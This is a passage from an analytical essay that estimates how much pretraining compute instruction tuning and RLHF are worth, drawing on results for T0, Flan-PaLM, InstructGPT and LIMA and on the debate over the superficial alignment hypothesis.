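By these medians, T0 has seven wins, two near-ties (COPA and WSC) and two clear losses. The win on WiC deserves little weight. GPT-3 scored zero on it at every size, though random guessing would get half the questions right, so the problem is presumably the answer format. The wins on inference and Story Cloze are more convincing, and most are large.

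On 13 of 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a community collection of unusual tests, at least one version of T0 also beat all the untuned Google models available for comparison.

### Sensitivity to wording

Using medians for T0 puts it at a disadvantage, because OpenAI could choose a prompt that suited GPT-3. To see how much the choice mattered, Sanh and colleagues ran GPT-3 on RTE through OpenAI's API with the same ten prompts they had used for T0. GPT-3 scored 58.8% with the prompt OpenAI had published, a little below the published 63.5%. Its median over the other nine was 53%, barely better than guessing. T0's median over all ten was 81%, so a user who writes an ordinary request would see a larger gap between the models than the table suggests.

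FLAN was also sensitive to prompt wording. On CB it averaged 64.1% across its templates and reached 83.9% with the template that did best on development data.

Tuning on more varied wording seems to help. T0's median on CB was 51% with one template per dataset, 64% with an average of 5.7, and 79% with about eight, including templates that changed the task. Going from one template to 5.7 raised the median on 8 of the 11 datasets and narrowed the spread between prompts on 7. Wei's group had found almost no benefit from extra templates. Sanh's group thought the difference might be that their own templates were more varied. One of them, for example, presents the user as a Quora administrator who wants to know whether two questions can be merged.

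Prompt wording can also lower T0's scores. On HellaSwag, where T0 did worst, removing the instructions and leaving only the text to complete raised its median score from 34% to 58%.

### What T0's win is worth in compute

The factor of 16 in the claim about T0 compares parameter counts. GPT-3 took only 9.5 times as much training compute as the 11-billion-parameter T5, which used 3.30 × 10²² FLOP according to the training-compute table in the GPT-3 paper by Brown and colleagues.

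Two differences between the models explain the change. T5 trained on a trillion tokens, 3.3 times as many as GPT-3, which narrows the gap. But T5 also splits its parameters between an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. Each token passes through only one of these, so training takes about half the operations that the formula 6 × P × D would give, and the gap widens again:

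15.9 ÷ 3.33 × 2 ≈ 9.5

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) says T5's compute was also low because its developers stopped training when accuracy was good enough, rather than as high as possible.

T0's base model had trained on next-token prediction for another 100 billion tokens, which brings the ratio down to about 8.7. Tuning T0 took 27 hours on a computer half the size of the one that had pretrained T5 for 528 hours, so it used about 2.6% as much machine time.

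The lower bound is therefore about 8.7, not 16, where T0 beats GPT-3. A smaller version of T0, with 3 billion parameters, narrowly beat GPT-3 on Story Cloze (85.1%) and RTE (64.1%). Its base model took about 10²² FLOP to train by the same accounting, so the lower bound on those two datasets is about 32. The smaller version did no better than chance on ANLI.

The figures are very different for the datasets on which T0 did worse than GPT-3. On Winogrande, T0 falls between the GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, which took roughly a tenth of T0's training compute. On HellaSwag with instructions, T0 matches the smallest GPT-3 model, which took about 1/160 of T0's compute. Without the instructions, it falls between the same two models as on Winogrande, at about a twelfth of T0's compute. Removing the instructions from HellaSwag therefore changed the result by a factor of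 about 14.

None of these ratios isolates the effect of tuning, because T5 and GPT-3 are very different models. T5 was trained on cleaned web pages, and for most of its pretraining it learned to fill in missing pieces of text using the words on both sides. Sanh's group cite repeated findings that this kind of pretraining prepares a model much better for later tuning, so GPT-3 might have gained less from the same tuning data.

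But it is poor preparation for zero-shot tests. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, T0's base model scored 6.2%, while a GPT-3 model of about the same size scored 72.5%. T0 scored 18.7%, or 40.5% with OpenAI's prompt format and version of the data. The researchers suspected that GPT-3 had seen many of the test passages in pretraining, and left LAMBADA out of their main comparison.

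Base T5 follows prompts so poorly that the estimated compute value of tuning can change by two orders of magnitude depending on the comparison used. On Story Cloze, base T5 scored below the smallest GPT-3, which got 63.3%, while T0 scored above the largest. Tuning therefore moved the model past the whole GPT-3 range, which spans a factor of 1,400 in compute. A reader could quote the gain as "more than 1,400" times, or as "more than 8.7" times by comparing the largest GPT-3's compute with T5's. Using the larger figure means counting base T5's failure to answer in the right form as a lack of pretraining, even though base T5 had 160 times the smallest GPT-3's compute. The smaller figure is safer, but it still includes any advantage that T5 had as a starting point.

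### Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM

*Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (Chung et al., 2022) introduced Google's next models, which allow a comparison within one family. Chung and colleagues expanded the tuning data to 1,836 tasks and used it to tune both T5 and PaLM, a family of base models with 8 billion, 62 billion and 540 billion parameters. The data mixed zero-shot prompts, few-shot prompts and chain-of-thought prompts, which have the model write out its reasoning before it answers.

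In *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning*, Zhou, Du and colleagues (2023) list the scores of these models beside those of their base models. They re-tuned T5 themselves, for 200,000 steps of 32 sequences with up to 2,048 tokens each. That is at most 13 billion tokens, or 1.2% of the number used to pretrain T5. The same number would be 1.7% of PaLM's 780 billion pretraining tokens.

Two of the benchmarks, MMLU and BBH (BIG-Bench Hard), are absent from the tuning data. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and guessing scores about 25%. BBH has 23 difficult reasoning tasks. The models had to answer directly but saw five examples on MMLU and three on BBH, so the base models had more help than in the FLAN and T0 comparisons. The table's T5 compute figures use the same accounting as above, and its PaLM figures come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*.

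| Model | Pretraining FLOP | MMLU, base → tuned | BBH, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 780 million | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 25.1 → 44.7 | 27.7 → 34.7 |
| T5, 3 billion | 9.9 × 10²¹ | 25.3 → 50.3 | 27.4 → 40.2 |
| T5, 11 billion | 3.6 × 10²² | 26.1 → 52.6 | 29.5 → 45.6 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 3.7 × 10²² | 24.3 → 49.3 | 30.8 → 36.4 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 55.1 → 59.6 | 37.4 → 47.5 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 71.3 → 73.5 | 49.1 → 57.9 |

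Some small tuned models outscore larger base models on these benchmarks. The 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 beat the 62-billion-parameter PaLM on BBH with about 29 times less compute. On MMLU, the 780-million-parameter Flan-T5 beat the 8-billion-parameter PaLM by 20 points with about 14 times less compute. But the 8-billion-parameter PaLM scored at about chance on MMLU, so any model that could answer some of the questions would have beaten it. Even the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scored below the 62-billion-parameter PaLM on MMLU.

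The choice of tuning data can matter as much as the decision to tune. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou et al., 2023) tuned the same 3-billion-parameter T5 on several public collections and tested it zero-shot on MMLU. The model scored 35.6% with Super-Natural Instructions, 41.4% with the original FLAN data and 50.3% with the 2022 FLAN data. Training on both few-shot and zero-shot prompts improved results in both settings. Scores on held-out tasks kept rising with the number of tuning tasks for all but the smallest model.

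Longpre and colleagues also found that this 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 beat the 175-billion-parameter OPT-IML on MMLU, 52.4% to 47.1%, with examples in the prompt. Because both models are tuned, the 58-fold size ratio reflects differences in base models and tuning data, and is not a CEG.

PaLM gives the cleanest estimate because its three sizes differ little except in scale and were all trained on the same number of tokens. Neither of the two smaller models, once tuned, matched the next larger base model on MMLU or BBH. Tuning the 8-billion-parameter model was therefore worth less than the 7.8-fold increase in compute to the 62-billion-parameter model, and tuning the 62-billion-parameter model was worth less than the 8.7-fold increase to the largest.

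Interpolation gives more specific figures. On MMLU, tuning the smallest PaLM added 25.0 points, and the step to the next base model added 30.8:

CEG = 7.8^(25.0/30.8) ≈ 5.3

The same calculation gives 5.7 for that model on BBH. For the 62-billion-parameter model it gives 1.8 on MMLU and 6.5 on BBH. The 5.3 figure is the least reliable of these, because linear interpolation works poorly when one endpoint is a model that scores near chance. The largest tuned model scored above every base model in the family, so the calculation gives no upper bound on its gain.

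Zhou's table also includes four question-answering datasets that were part of the tuning data. On these, the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM did beat the 62-billion-parameter base model, 75.1% to 70.4%, perhaps partly because tuning had made the task familiar. The gain on BBH nearly disappeared when the prompts asked for written-out reasoning. With those prompts, tuning added 1.0 point at 8 billion parameters and 1.9 points at 62 billion, a CEG of about 1.2 in both cases.

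## The case that tuning brings out abilities the base model already has

Flan-PaLM's advantage on BBH nearly disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning, and raters liked InstructGPT's answers even though its benchmark scores hardly changed. Both results make sense if the base model already has most of the ability a task needs and tuning mainly makes that ability easier to reach, which researchers call elicitation. If this explanation is right, a tuned model can beat a base model 100 times its size without having gained any knowledge from tuning.

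### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known version of this view is the superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed in *LIMA* by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), a group led by Meta. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, their word for instruction tuning and RLHF, teaches the model which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. A subdistribution is part of the range of text a base model might produce. GPT-3 could continue the Moon prompt as a list of exercises, a forum thread or an answer, and tuning makes answers the usual choice. They also drew a corollary that is easier to test, which is that a small set of examples should be enough if alignment is mostly about style.

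The researchers tuned LLaMA, a Meta base model with 65 billion parameters, using only 1,000 examples and no RLHF. They took 400 examples from Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of academic tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves, in the consistent tone of a helpful assistant. The examples total about 750,000 tokens, and the researchers kept a version of the model from between the 5th and 10th pass through them. The tuning therefore used at most 7.5 million tokens, about a thirtieth of what FLAN used.

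Crowdworkers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts. They judged its answer equal or better 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4, which means they preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. The comparison with the fifth model is the most informative, because that model was the same LLaMA model tuned on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset. Raters tended to prefer LIMA, so having 52 times as many examples did not make up for any shortfall in their quality.

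Some smaller experiments also suggest that tuning brings out existing abilities. Training a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve its helpfulness, as graded by ChatGPT, while filtering the examples for quality raised the grade by half a point on a six-point scale. LIMA was trained on data that contained no conversations, and the model lost track of the conversation within three exchanges in 6 of 10 test chats. Adding 30 conversations to the data raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the model had already gained the ability to converse in pretraining, because 30 examples are very few to teach it from nothing.

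LIMA gives no CEG, because the raters never saw answers from untuned LLaMA. The researchers wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts themselves and acknowledge that the people who wrote test prompts had been in contact with those who wrote training prompts. A forum post, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, objects that the evidence is unusually thin for a claim about capabilities, since LIMA was not tested on benchmarks. There is also some doubt about what made the 1,000 training examples good. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues found in *Long Is More for Alignment* that training on the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from standard datasets beat LIMA's careful selection, as judged by GPT-4 and PaLM-2. That supports the claim that 1,000 examples can be enough, but the judges may have partly rewarded length.

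### Exam scores before and after tuning

Two months before LIMA came out, OpenAI had published the kind of test that LIMA lacked. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the base model with the RLHF version on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version 74.0%. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the report is still the usual reference for the claim that RLHF doesn't change a model's knowledge.

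Individual results varied much more than the averages suggest. The RLHF version did better on 13 exams and worse on 15, and the average change, up or down, was 5.5 points. It gained 13.4 points in AP Chemistry and lost 13.3 in AP Microeconomics. Much of this variation could be chance. The AMC 12, a mathematics contest, has 25 questions, so its rise from 20% to 32% is only three more right answers.

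OpenAI showed both models worked questions from a similar exam, with explanations, and had them write an explanation before choosing an answer. These examples make the task clear to a base model, so the comparison mainly tests knowledge and reasoning. The tie puts the CEG of RLHF at about 1 on this test. OpenAI left essays and other free responses out of the comparison because its prompts for them probably favoured a model that follows instructions.

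Results for newer open models are more mixed. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) compares eight base models from four families with their tuned versions on MMLU, with five examples in the prompt. After tuning, Mistral-7B and the 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 models stayed level or lost less than 2 points, while Gemma-2-2B and the 1B and 3B Llama 3.2 models gained 5 to 9 points.

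Wang used only 30 questions per subject and ran each test once, with about 1.2 points of noise in each score, so the losses may not be real. The gains are too large to dismiss as noise. Model size does not explain them either, because the 3-billion-parameter Llama improved and the Qwen model of the same size did not.

These results count somewhat against the strongest form of the hypothesis, since five examples should already have shown the base models the format. Among the eight models, those whose weights changed most during tuning also tended to gain most on MMLU (a correlation of 0.82). Wang takes this as a sign that heavier tuning adds some knowledge as a side effect, but cautions against drawing strong conclusions from eight models. The models also differ in architecture, data and recipe.

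### Evidence from inside the network

Tuning changed the weights very little in all eight models, but this doesn't show that tuning is superficial, because a small change can have a large effect. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, examined a similar argument based on the effective rank of the weights, roughly the number of independent directions they use. Tuning barely changes that rank, but a random change of the same size also barely changed it, while cutting a model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 60% to 5%.

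A better approach is to check whether the network contains information that its answer fails to use. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, did this for six base models and their tuned versions using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. In one test, the models judged whether statements were true, including statements containing "not". Probes could identify the true statements at or near the maximum possible accuracy in every model, yet several base models answered poorly until they were tuned. This is very direct evidence that tuning brings out an ability the base model already has, though only for a simple judgement.

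The other main test, in which models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI, had the opposite result. The probes again separated the texts well, but the models' answers did not, and tuning made the answers worse on average. Laubrock considers the findings about how the models represent the text largely consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis. But the changes from tuning were not confined to the network's last layers, and they could affect a judgement considerably. Elicitation can evidently fail, and a tuned model's answers may not reflect information that the model represents well.

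### Task complexity

Part of the dispute comes from words such as "knowledge" and "superficial", which the LIMA paper never defined. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity. The complexity of a task is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it. When the program may use a model's weights for free, the definition becomes

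C(T, δ | θ) = the smallest length(P) for which score(P with θ, on T) ≥ δ

where T is the task, δ the target score, θ the model's weights and P a program. Take grade-school mathematics problems and a target of 90%. A program written from scratch would have to parse English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. A program that can call a capable language model may need little more than a prompt. The hypothesis then says that many useful tasks are complex on their own but have short programs once a pretrained model is available.

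No procedure can find the shortest program in general. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore built many programs, measured their lengths and scores, and kept the best at each length. Their figures are upper limits, and shorter programs may exist. They counted the Python script and everything stored with it, but not standard software libraries. The programs were of three kinds, each based on an existing argument for the hypothesis:

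| Kind of program | What it stores | Where it did best |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A few solved examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task | Shortest programs |
| Training data | Examples on which the program trains the model before it answers | Middle lengths |
| Added weights | An adapter, a small set of extra parameters already trained on the task | Longest programs |

The programs use the model to compress the text they store, so text the model predicts well takes up very little space, and a surprising fact takes up more.

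The experiments used open models with published training data: SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and Olmo 3, with 7 billion and 32 billion. Without help, the base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, or roughly 90 words of plain English) raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. For translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter model from 22.6 to 34.4 on a 100-point scale of overlap with reference translations. The models needed much larger programs, a little over 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes), to reach their best scores on IFEval, which tests whether they follow instructions such as "use only lowercase".

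Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models at different stages of training. With random weights, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 never got above 1.1% on GSM8K, whatever program they tried. After pretraining, it could reach 67.6% with a program of 5 million bits. Its best IFEval score, 68.5%, took a program of 25 million bits. Once the developers had tuned the model, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made almost no difference to its scores. Tuning therefore shortened the program needed for top performance by a factor of about 500 on GSM8K and 2,500 on IFEval. The researchers interpret this to mean that tuning makes it easy to get the good scores that pretraining has already made possible.

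Reading this as pure elicitation has two problems. The tuning data for both models included training material for GSM8K and IFEval, which the researchers say could explain part of the effect. Tuning also raised the best scores, with SmolLM3's going from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K. Getting 58.4% from the base model took a program of about 50 billion bits, which is the size of the whole model (3 billion parameters at 16 bits each). A program that long can replace the weights, so it is no evidence that the ability was easy to bring out.

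Some of those 24 points may not come from tuning. For most of their experiments, Vergara-Browne and colleagues used the last checkpoint from SmolLM3's first stage of pretraining as the base model, but SmolLM3's developers trained that checkpoint on another 3.2 trillion tokens before tuning it.

### Bits and compute

Task complexity and the CEG both measure the gap between a base model and a tuned one. The CEG expresses it as extra pretraining compute. Task complexity keeps the base model fixed and measures how much information a program has to add to match the tuned model's score.

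The two can rank the same gains in opposite order. The 4,358-bit program added at least 42.6 points to the largest Olmo 3 model's GSM8K score. Suppose base models gain 10 points on this test for every tenfold increase in compute, an invented slope. The improvement would then have a CEG of

10^(42.6/10) ≈ 18,000

A program of 1.2 million bits brought the same model to 78.4%. It used about 275 times as many bits as the first gain required, but the 6.2 points it added are equivalent to only a fourfold increase in compute at the same slope. The first gain therefore looks enormous and the second modest when measured by CEG, but the first looks trivial when measured in bits. A user who types only the bare question would need a vastly larger base model to match the first gain, although this model needed only 545 bytes to achieve it.

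The bit count that Vergara-Browne and colleagues use also leaves out the work of finding the program, since it measures only the finished program's length. A short program can come from a long search or a compute-heavy training run, so a low bit count does not mean that tuning took little compute.

### Objections from reasoning tasks

The most thorough early criticism came from Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They pointed out that LIMA's evidence consisted of win rates in chat, where a change of style can make a large difference. They tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step question answering. Scores rose roughly as D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and b is a constant that differs by model and task. Under this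 formula, each doubling of the data multiplies the score by the same factor, so scores don't level off after a small set of examples. The formula can only hold over a limited range, since no score can exceed 100%.

They also sorted the mistakes into format errors and reasoning errors. About 100 examples were enough to teach the models the format, which was to break a problem into smaller questions and answer them in turn, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew, and they correlated more closely with the total number of mistakes than format errors did.

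In the experiment most relevant to LIMA, Raghavendra and colleagues tuned one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples and other copies on 1,000 examples of the task being tested. They measured accuracy, and had GPT-4o judge which answers were better:

| Test | Accuracy, LIMA data | Accuracy, task data | Judge preferred LIMA data | Judge preferred task data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
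| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On GSM8K, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was right less than a third as often. The judge was a language model, so people might choose differently. Still, the result shows that a less accurate model can have a higher win rate, and win rates were LIMA's main evidence. On the multi-step questions, the model with the higher win rate was also more accurate.

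Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether tuning can add facts. They collected 100 news events from after the base model's training data ended and wrote two questions about each. One asked for a fact, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The other required a further step, such as naming that artist's father. Tuning on the events raised the base model's accuracy on the direct questions from 8% to 65%, but the tuned model answered only 37% of the two-step questions correctly. A copy first trained on multi-step reasoning with older material scored 81% on the direct questions and 55% on the two-step questions.

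So tuning can add knowledge. But a hundred facts are very few compared with everything in the pretraining text, and a defender of the hypothesis can point out that it is qualified by the words "almost entirely". The better results after reasoning practice might reflect a new skill, or easier access to one the base model already had.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis never required scores to level off after a few examples. They include the target score in their definition because a higher target can require more information. This is fair, but it turns a yes-or-no claim into a matter of degree. They decline to say how short a program must be, or how high a score, before adaptation counts as superficial. Both sides could therefore cite the same curves as support, because most of the improvement in score takes very few bits and the last part takes many.

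### Elicitation without superficiality

Nathan Lambert, who works on tuning open models, rejects the superficial alignment hypothesis but accepts that tuning elicits abilities the base model already has. In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, he compares a base model to a Formula 1 car. The chassis and engine are mostly fixed when the season begins, and good teams then gain a lot of speed by improving the aerodynamics. His example is OLMoE, an open model whose average score rose from 35 to 48 between two tuned versions with most of the pretraining unchanged.

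Lambert objects to the word "superficial". Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can get a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests, and he thinks it is misleading to describe that change in behaviour as style. He repeats the argument in his book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). He accepts that tuning can teach new skills, but says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new. He considers it safer to assume that the model was exposed to the skill in pretraining.

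One project kept improving a model's mathematics with up to 14 million examples, which seems to show that tuning teaches new abilities. But Lambert notes that most of the gain came early, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems now reaches far higher scores. He thinks a method that needs so few problems must be drawing on abilities the model already has.

In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) tuned a base model with 1 billion parameters on eight examples, then applied reinforcement learning with GSM8K problems, rewarding correct answers. All eight examples were wrong (in one, 655 + 115 comes to 26), so they can only have taught the layout of an answer. The model still solved 69.3% of the test problems within two attempts, compared with 60.7% when it was tuned on thousands of correct solutions instead and 35.0% when it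 saw no examples before reinforcement learning.

The source of the mathematical ability is less clear. The reinforcement learning ran for 40,000 steps with eight attempts at each, or 320,000 attempts, and each provided some information about what works. Improvement after reinforcement learning on a few problems is therefore weaker evidence for elicitation than improvement after imitating a few examples.

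*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the strongest position, that later training cannot elicit a capability that pretraining never supplied. Its evidence is that 1,000 reasoning examples were enough to match o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Latent ability is a good explanation for that result, but the result cannot show that later training never teaches anything new. According to *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability or only sharpens what the base model does depends on how developers train the model. The paper also found that base models more likely to solve a problem at least once in several attempts generally did better after reinforcement learning. This fits Lambert's view that the base model sets most of the potential.

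### Usefulness and knowledge

If elicitation explains most of the gain, tuning can give users a large, real CEG while adding very little new knowledge. Any facts about Apollo 11 that GPT-3 learned in pretraining don't help someone who asks about the Moon landing and gets more exercises instead of an answer. A small tuned model that answers the question is more useful to that person, even if it lacks an obscure date that only the large model learned.

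Forecasters would then have to be careful about multiplying the CEG of tuning by gains from later improvements. Making existing abilities accessible is largely a one-time gain for each base model. Once a tuned model reliably does what its base model could do, further progress has to come from more pretraining or tuning that teaches something new. A well-chosen prompt should also provide much of the gain without tuning.

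In safety testing, a base model's poor score is weak evidence that the model would still do poorly after slight changes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest applying their measure to models with downloadable weights, to estimate how much easier a release would make a dangerous task. If adding a few kilobytes is enough to unlock an ability, almost anyone with the weights can do it.

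## The case that no single multiplier exists

If tuning mainly makes existing abilities easier to reach, its value on a task should depend on how badly the base model handled that task. The multiplier could be enormous on one test and close to 1 on another, so no single figure would describe RLHF as a whole. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues against treating RLHF as an efficiency gain at all. Davidson and colleagues defend the CEG but concede that it misleads under several conditions. The scores OpenAI published for GPT-3 and InstructGPT show how often those conditions occur.

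### Usefulness without efficiency

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes sorts improvements in language models into five groups: better learning algorithms, methods for handling long texts, optimizations for particular hardware, better data, and changes that are "not really quantifiable" as efficiency. The last group includes RLHF, long reasoning, tool use and the handling of images. Byrnes is sure that these changes matter, but thinks that claims such as Epoch AI's estimate that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months have nothing to do with RLHF.

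The post gives little argument for putting RLHF in the fifth group, and Byrnes says it was quick work on a topic outside his expertise. In the discussion below the post, he explains that he believes Epoch AI measured performance by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text, which RLHF does not aim to improve. When Ouyang and colleagues mixed four pretraining examples into InstructGPT's RLHF for every practice answer, the model's error in predicting pretraining text often rose as training went on. A multiplier based on text prediction would then be below 1, even though raters strongly preferred the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* similarly lists instruction tuning among methods that change a model's usefulness without making pretraining more efficient.

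One commenter objected that RLHF can be quantified, arguing that tuned models do much better on benchmarks than prompted base models, so a much smaller tuned model can match a larger base model, and the difference in size is the efficiency gain. The commenter also thought perplexity had become a poor measure because developers have shifted their effort towards reasoning, which perplexity does not capture. Byrnes replied that the post was about two particular claims of exponential progress and was not meant to play down anything else.

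The objection uses the same reasoning as the CEG, and a number does exist whenever a small tuned model beats a larger base model. But doubling the efficiency of pretraining should help on nearly every test. If the number for RLHF varies by orders of magnitude between tests, calling it efficiency is misleading, and Byrnes's classification looks reasonable.

Some recent evidence suggests that extra compute and tuning improve different things. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analysed the scores on six benchmarks of about 7,000 models, most of which had been tuned by various developers. Three statistical factors, each a weighted mix of the six scores, accounted for about 95% of the variation. Only the first rose clearly with pretraining compute. If tuning changes a model's position on one of the other two, no amount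 of pretraining is equivalent to it.

The same researchers compared base models with the best tuned models at each level of compute, defining "best" as the 98th percentile of scores. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, base models scored close to the best tuned ones. On difficult mathematics problems and IFEval, which tests following precise instructions, they scored far lower. Part of the gap arises because the 98th percentile selects the most successful tuning recipes for each test. This should affect every benchmark, so it does not explain why the gap was small on MMLU-Pro and large on the other two.

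### The limits that Davidson and colleagues concede

Davidson and colleagues warn that a high CEG may mean only that extra training compute raises the score only slightly. The same gain in points gives a larger multiplier when the base models' curve is flatter. If extra compute doesn't raise the base models' score, no multiplier exists, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* treats the CEG as undefined where a method's performance levels off.

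Davidson and colleagues had this problem with Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google tuned on scientific text. When Minerva also used a majority vote among many attempted solutions, their straight-line method gave a CEG of 6 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and 1,200,000 on MATH, a set of competition problems. They called some of these estimates implausibly high. When they estimated the value of having a model write out its reasoning, the line sloped downwards for one set of algebra questions because the larger of the two base models had done worse than the smaller. This gave a CEG of 0.05, which they called meaningless.

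Zhang, Jin and colleagues found that larger base models often score below smaller ones, at least when the models come from different families. They also found that the best tuned scores follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows. The curve is flat at both ends, where models can barely do a task or have almost mastered it, so a straight line fitted at either end is likely to produce very large multipliers.

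A different problem is that the CEG has two reasonable definitions. Write base(C) and tuned(C) for the scores of a base model and a tuned model with pretraining compute C. Davidson and colleagues look for the factor m by which the base model's compute would have to grow:

base(m × C) = tuned(C)

They acknowledge that it would be equally valid to look for the factor d by which the tuned model's compute could shrink:

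tuned(C / d) = base(C)

The two factors differ, and both change with C, unless the gain is the same at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* therefore replaces the single multiplier with a function of compute. Its clearest example comes from pretraining, where transformers, the kind of network behind GPT-3, replaced an older kind called LSTMs. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of text prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates how fast algorithms improve, assumes that the rate is the same at every scale and acknowledges having too little data to test this.

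Finally, the gains from several techniques don't necessarily multiply. Davidson and colleagues suspected this but had no data to settle it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* provides some, again from pretraining. Its researchers reverted four components of a small modern transformer to older designs. Reverting them one at a time implied a combined gain of 3.55x, but reverting all four at once showed a gain of only 1.33x. Over the whole path from LSTM to modern transformer, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7x, while the measured gain was 7.9x. The researchers compare reverting a single component to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The old engine would do worse there than in a Model T because it doesn't fit the other parts, so the swap exaggerates the modern engine's own contribution.

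For tuning the overlap could be greater still, since a good prompt already provides some of what instruction tuning adds.

Forecasters nevertheless use a single multiplier for these improvements. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective pretraining compute, meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms, grows more than tenfold a year. It multiplies that by a further 3 a year for improvements after pretraining, including tool use, better prompting and new training data. The factor of 3 is an informal estimate from Anthropic. The combined factor of 30 is meaningful only if a year's improvements after pretraining are worth about the same across the tasks being forecast.

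### One small model on ten tests

InstructGPT is a good case for testing these objections because Ouyang and colleagues published automatic test scores for InstructGPT and GPT-3 at the same three sizes. The table places the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT on the curve of GPT-3 scores. All scores are on a scale of 0 to 100, but some are accuracies and others measure overlap with a reference answer.

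| Test | GPT-3, 1.3B | GPT-3, 6B | GPT-3, 175B | InstructGPT, 1.3B | CEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading with counting and sums) | 17.7 | 20.0 | 27.5 | 14.7 | below 1 |
| SQuADv2 (questions on a passage) | 52.0 | 58.7 | 64.3 | 45.5 | below 1 |
| French-to-English translation | 30.7 | 35.0 | 38.9 | 25.8 | below 1 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 54.9 | 67.3 | 78.1 | 55.2 | 1.04 |
| RTE (inference) | 52.7 | 61.7 | 56.3 | 53.8 | 1.2 |
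| QuAC (a series of questions on a passage) | 32.1 | 38.2 | 42.6 | 35.0 | 2.1 |
| WSC (pronouns) | 56.7 | 63.5 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 29 |
| SST (positive or negative film comments) | 59.2 | 61.6 | 89.8 | 81.2 | 48 |
| TruthfulQA (true and informative answers) | 19.3 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 28.5 | above 135 |
| Summarization | 18.2 | 19.7 | 19.6 | 21.4 | above 135 |

These are zero-shot scores, except that the TruthfulQA prompt includes six sample questions with answers to show the format.

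The multipliers come from interpolating each score against the logarithm of the parameter count, which stands in for compute within the GPT-3 family. On QuAC, InstructGPT's score lies between those of the two smaller GPT-3 models, 48% of the way up:

(35.04 − 32.13) / (38.19 − 32.13) = 0.48

CEG = (6 / 1.3)^0.48 ≈ 2.1

On SST the score lies between the two larger models, so the calculation includes the whole step from 1.3 billion to 6 billion parameters and 69.5% of the next:

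(81.2 − 61.6) / (89.8 − 61.6) = 0.695

CEG = (6 / 1.3) × (175 / 6)^0.695 ≈ 4.6 × 10.4 ≈ 48

Some of these figures are much less certain than others. HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, which puts the sampling error near half a point. The 0.3-point gain there is indistinguishable from zero, but the test rules out a large multiplier. WSC has only 104 questions, of which InstructGPT answered 72 correctly. Five fewer correct answers would have lowered the CEG from 29 to about 6, and five more would have raised it to 135. The gain on RTE is three questions out of 277.

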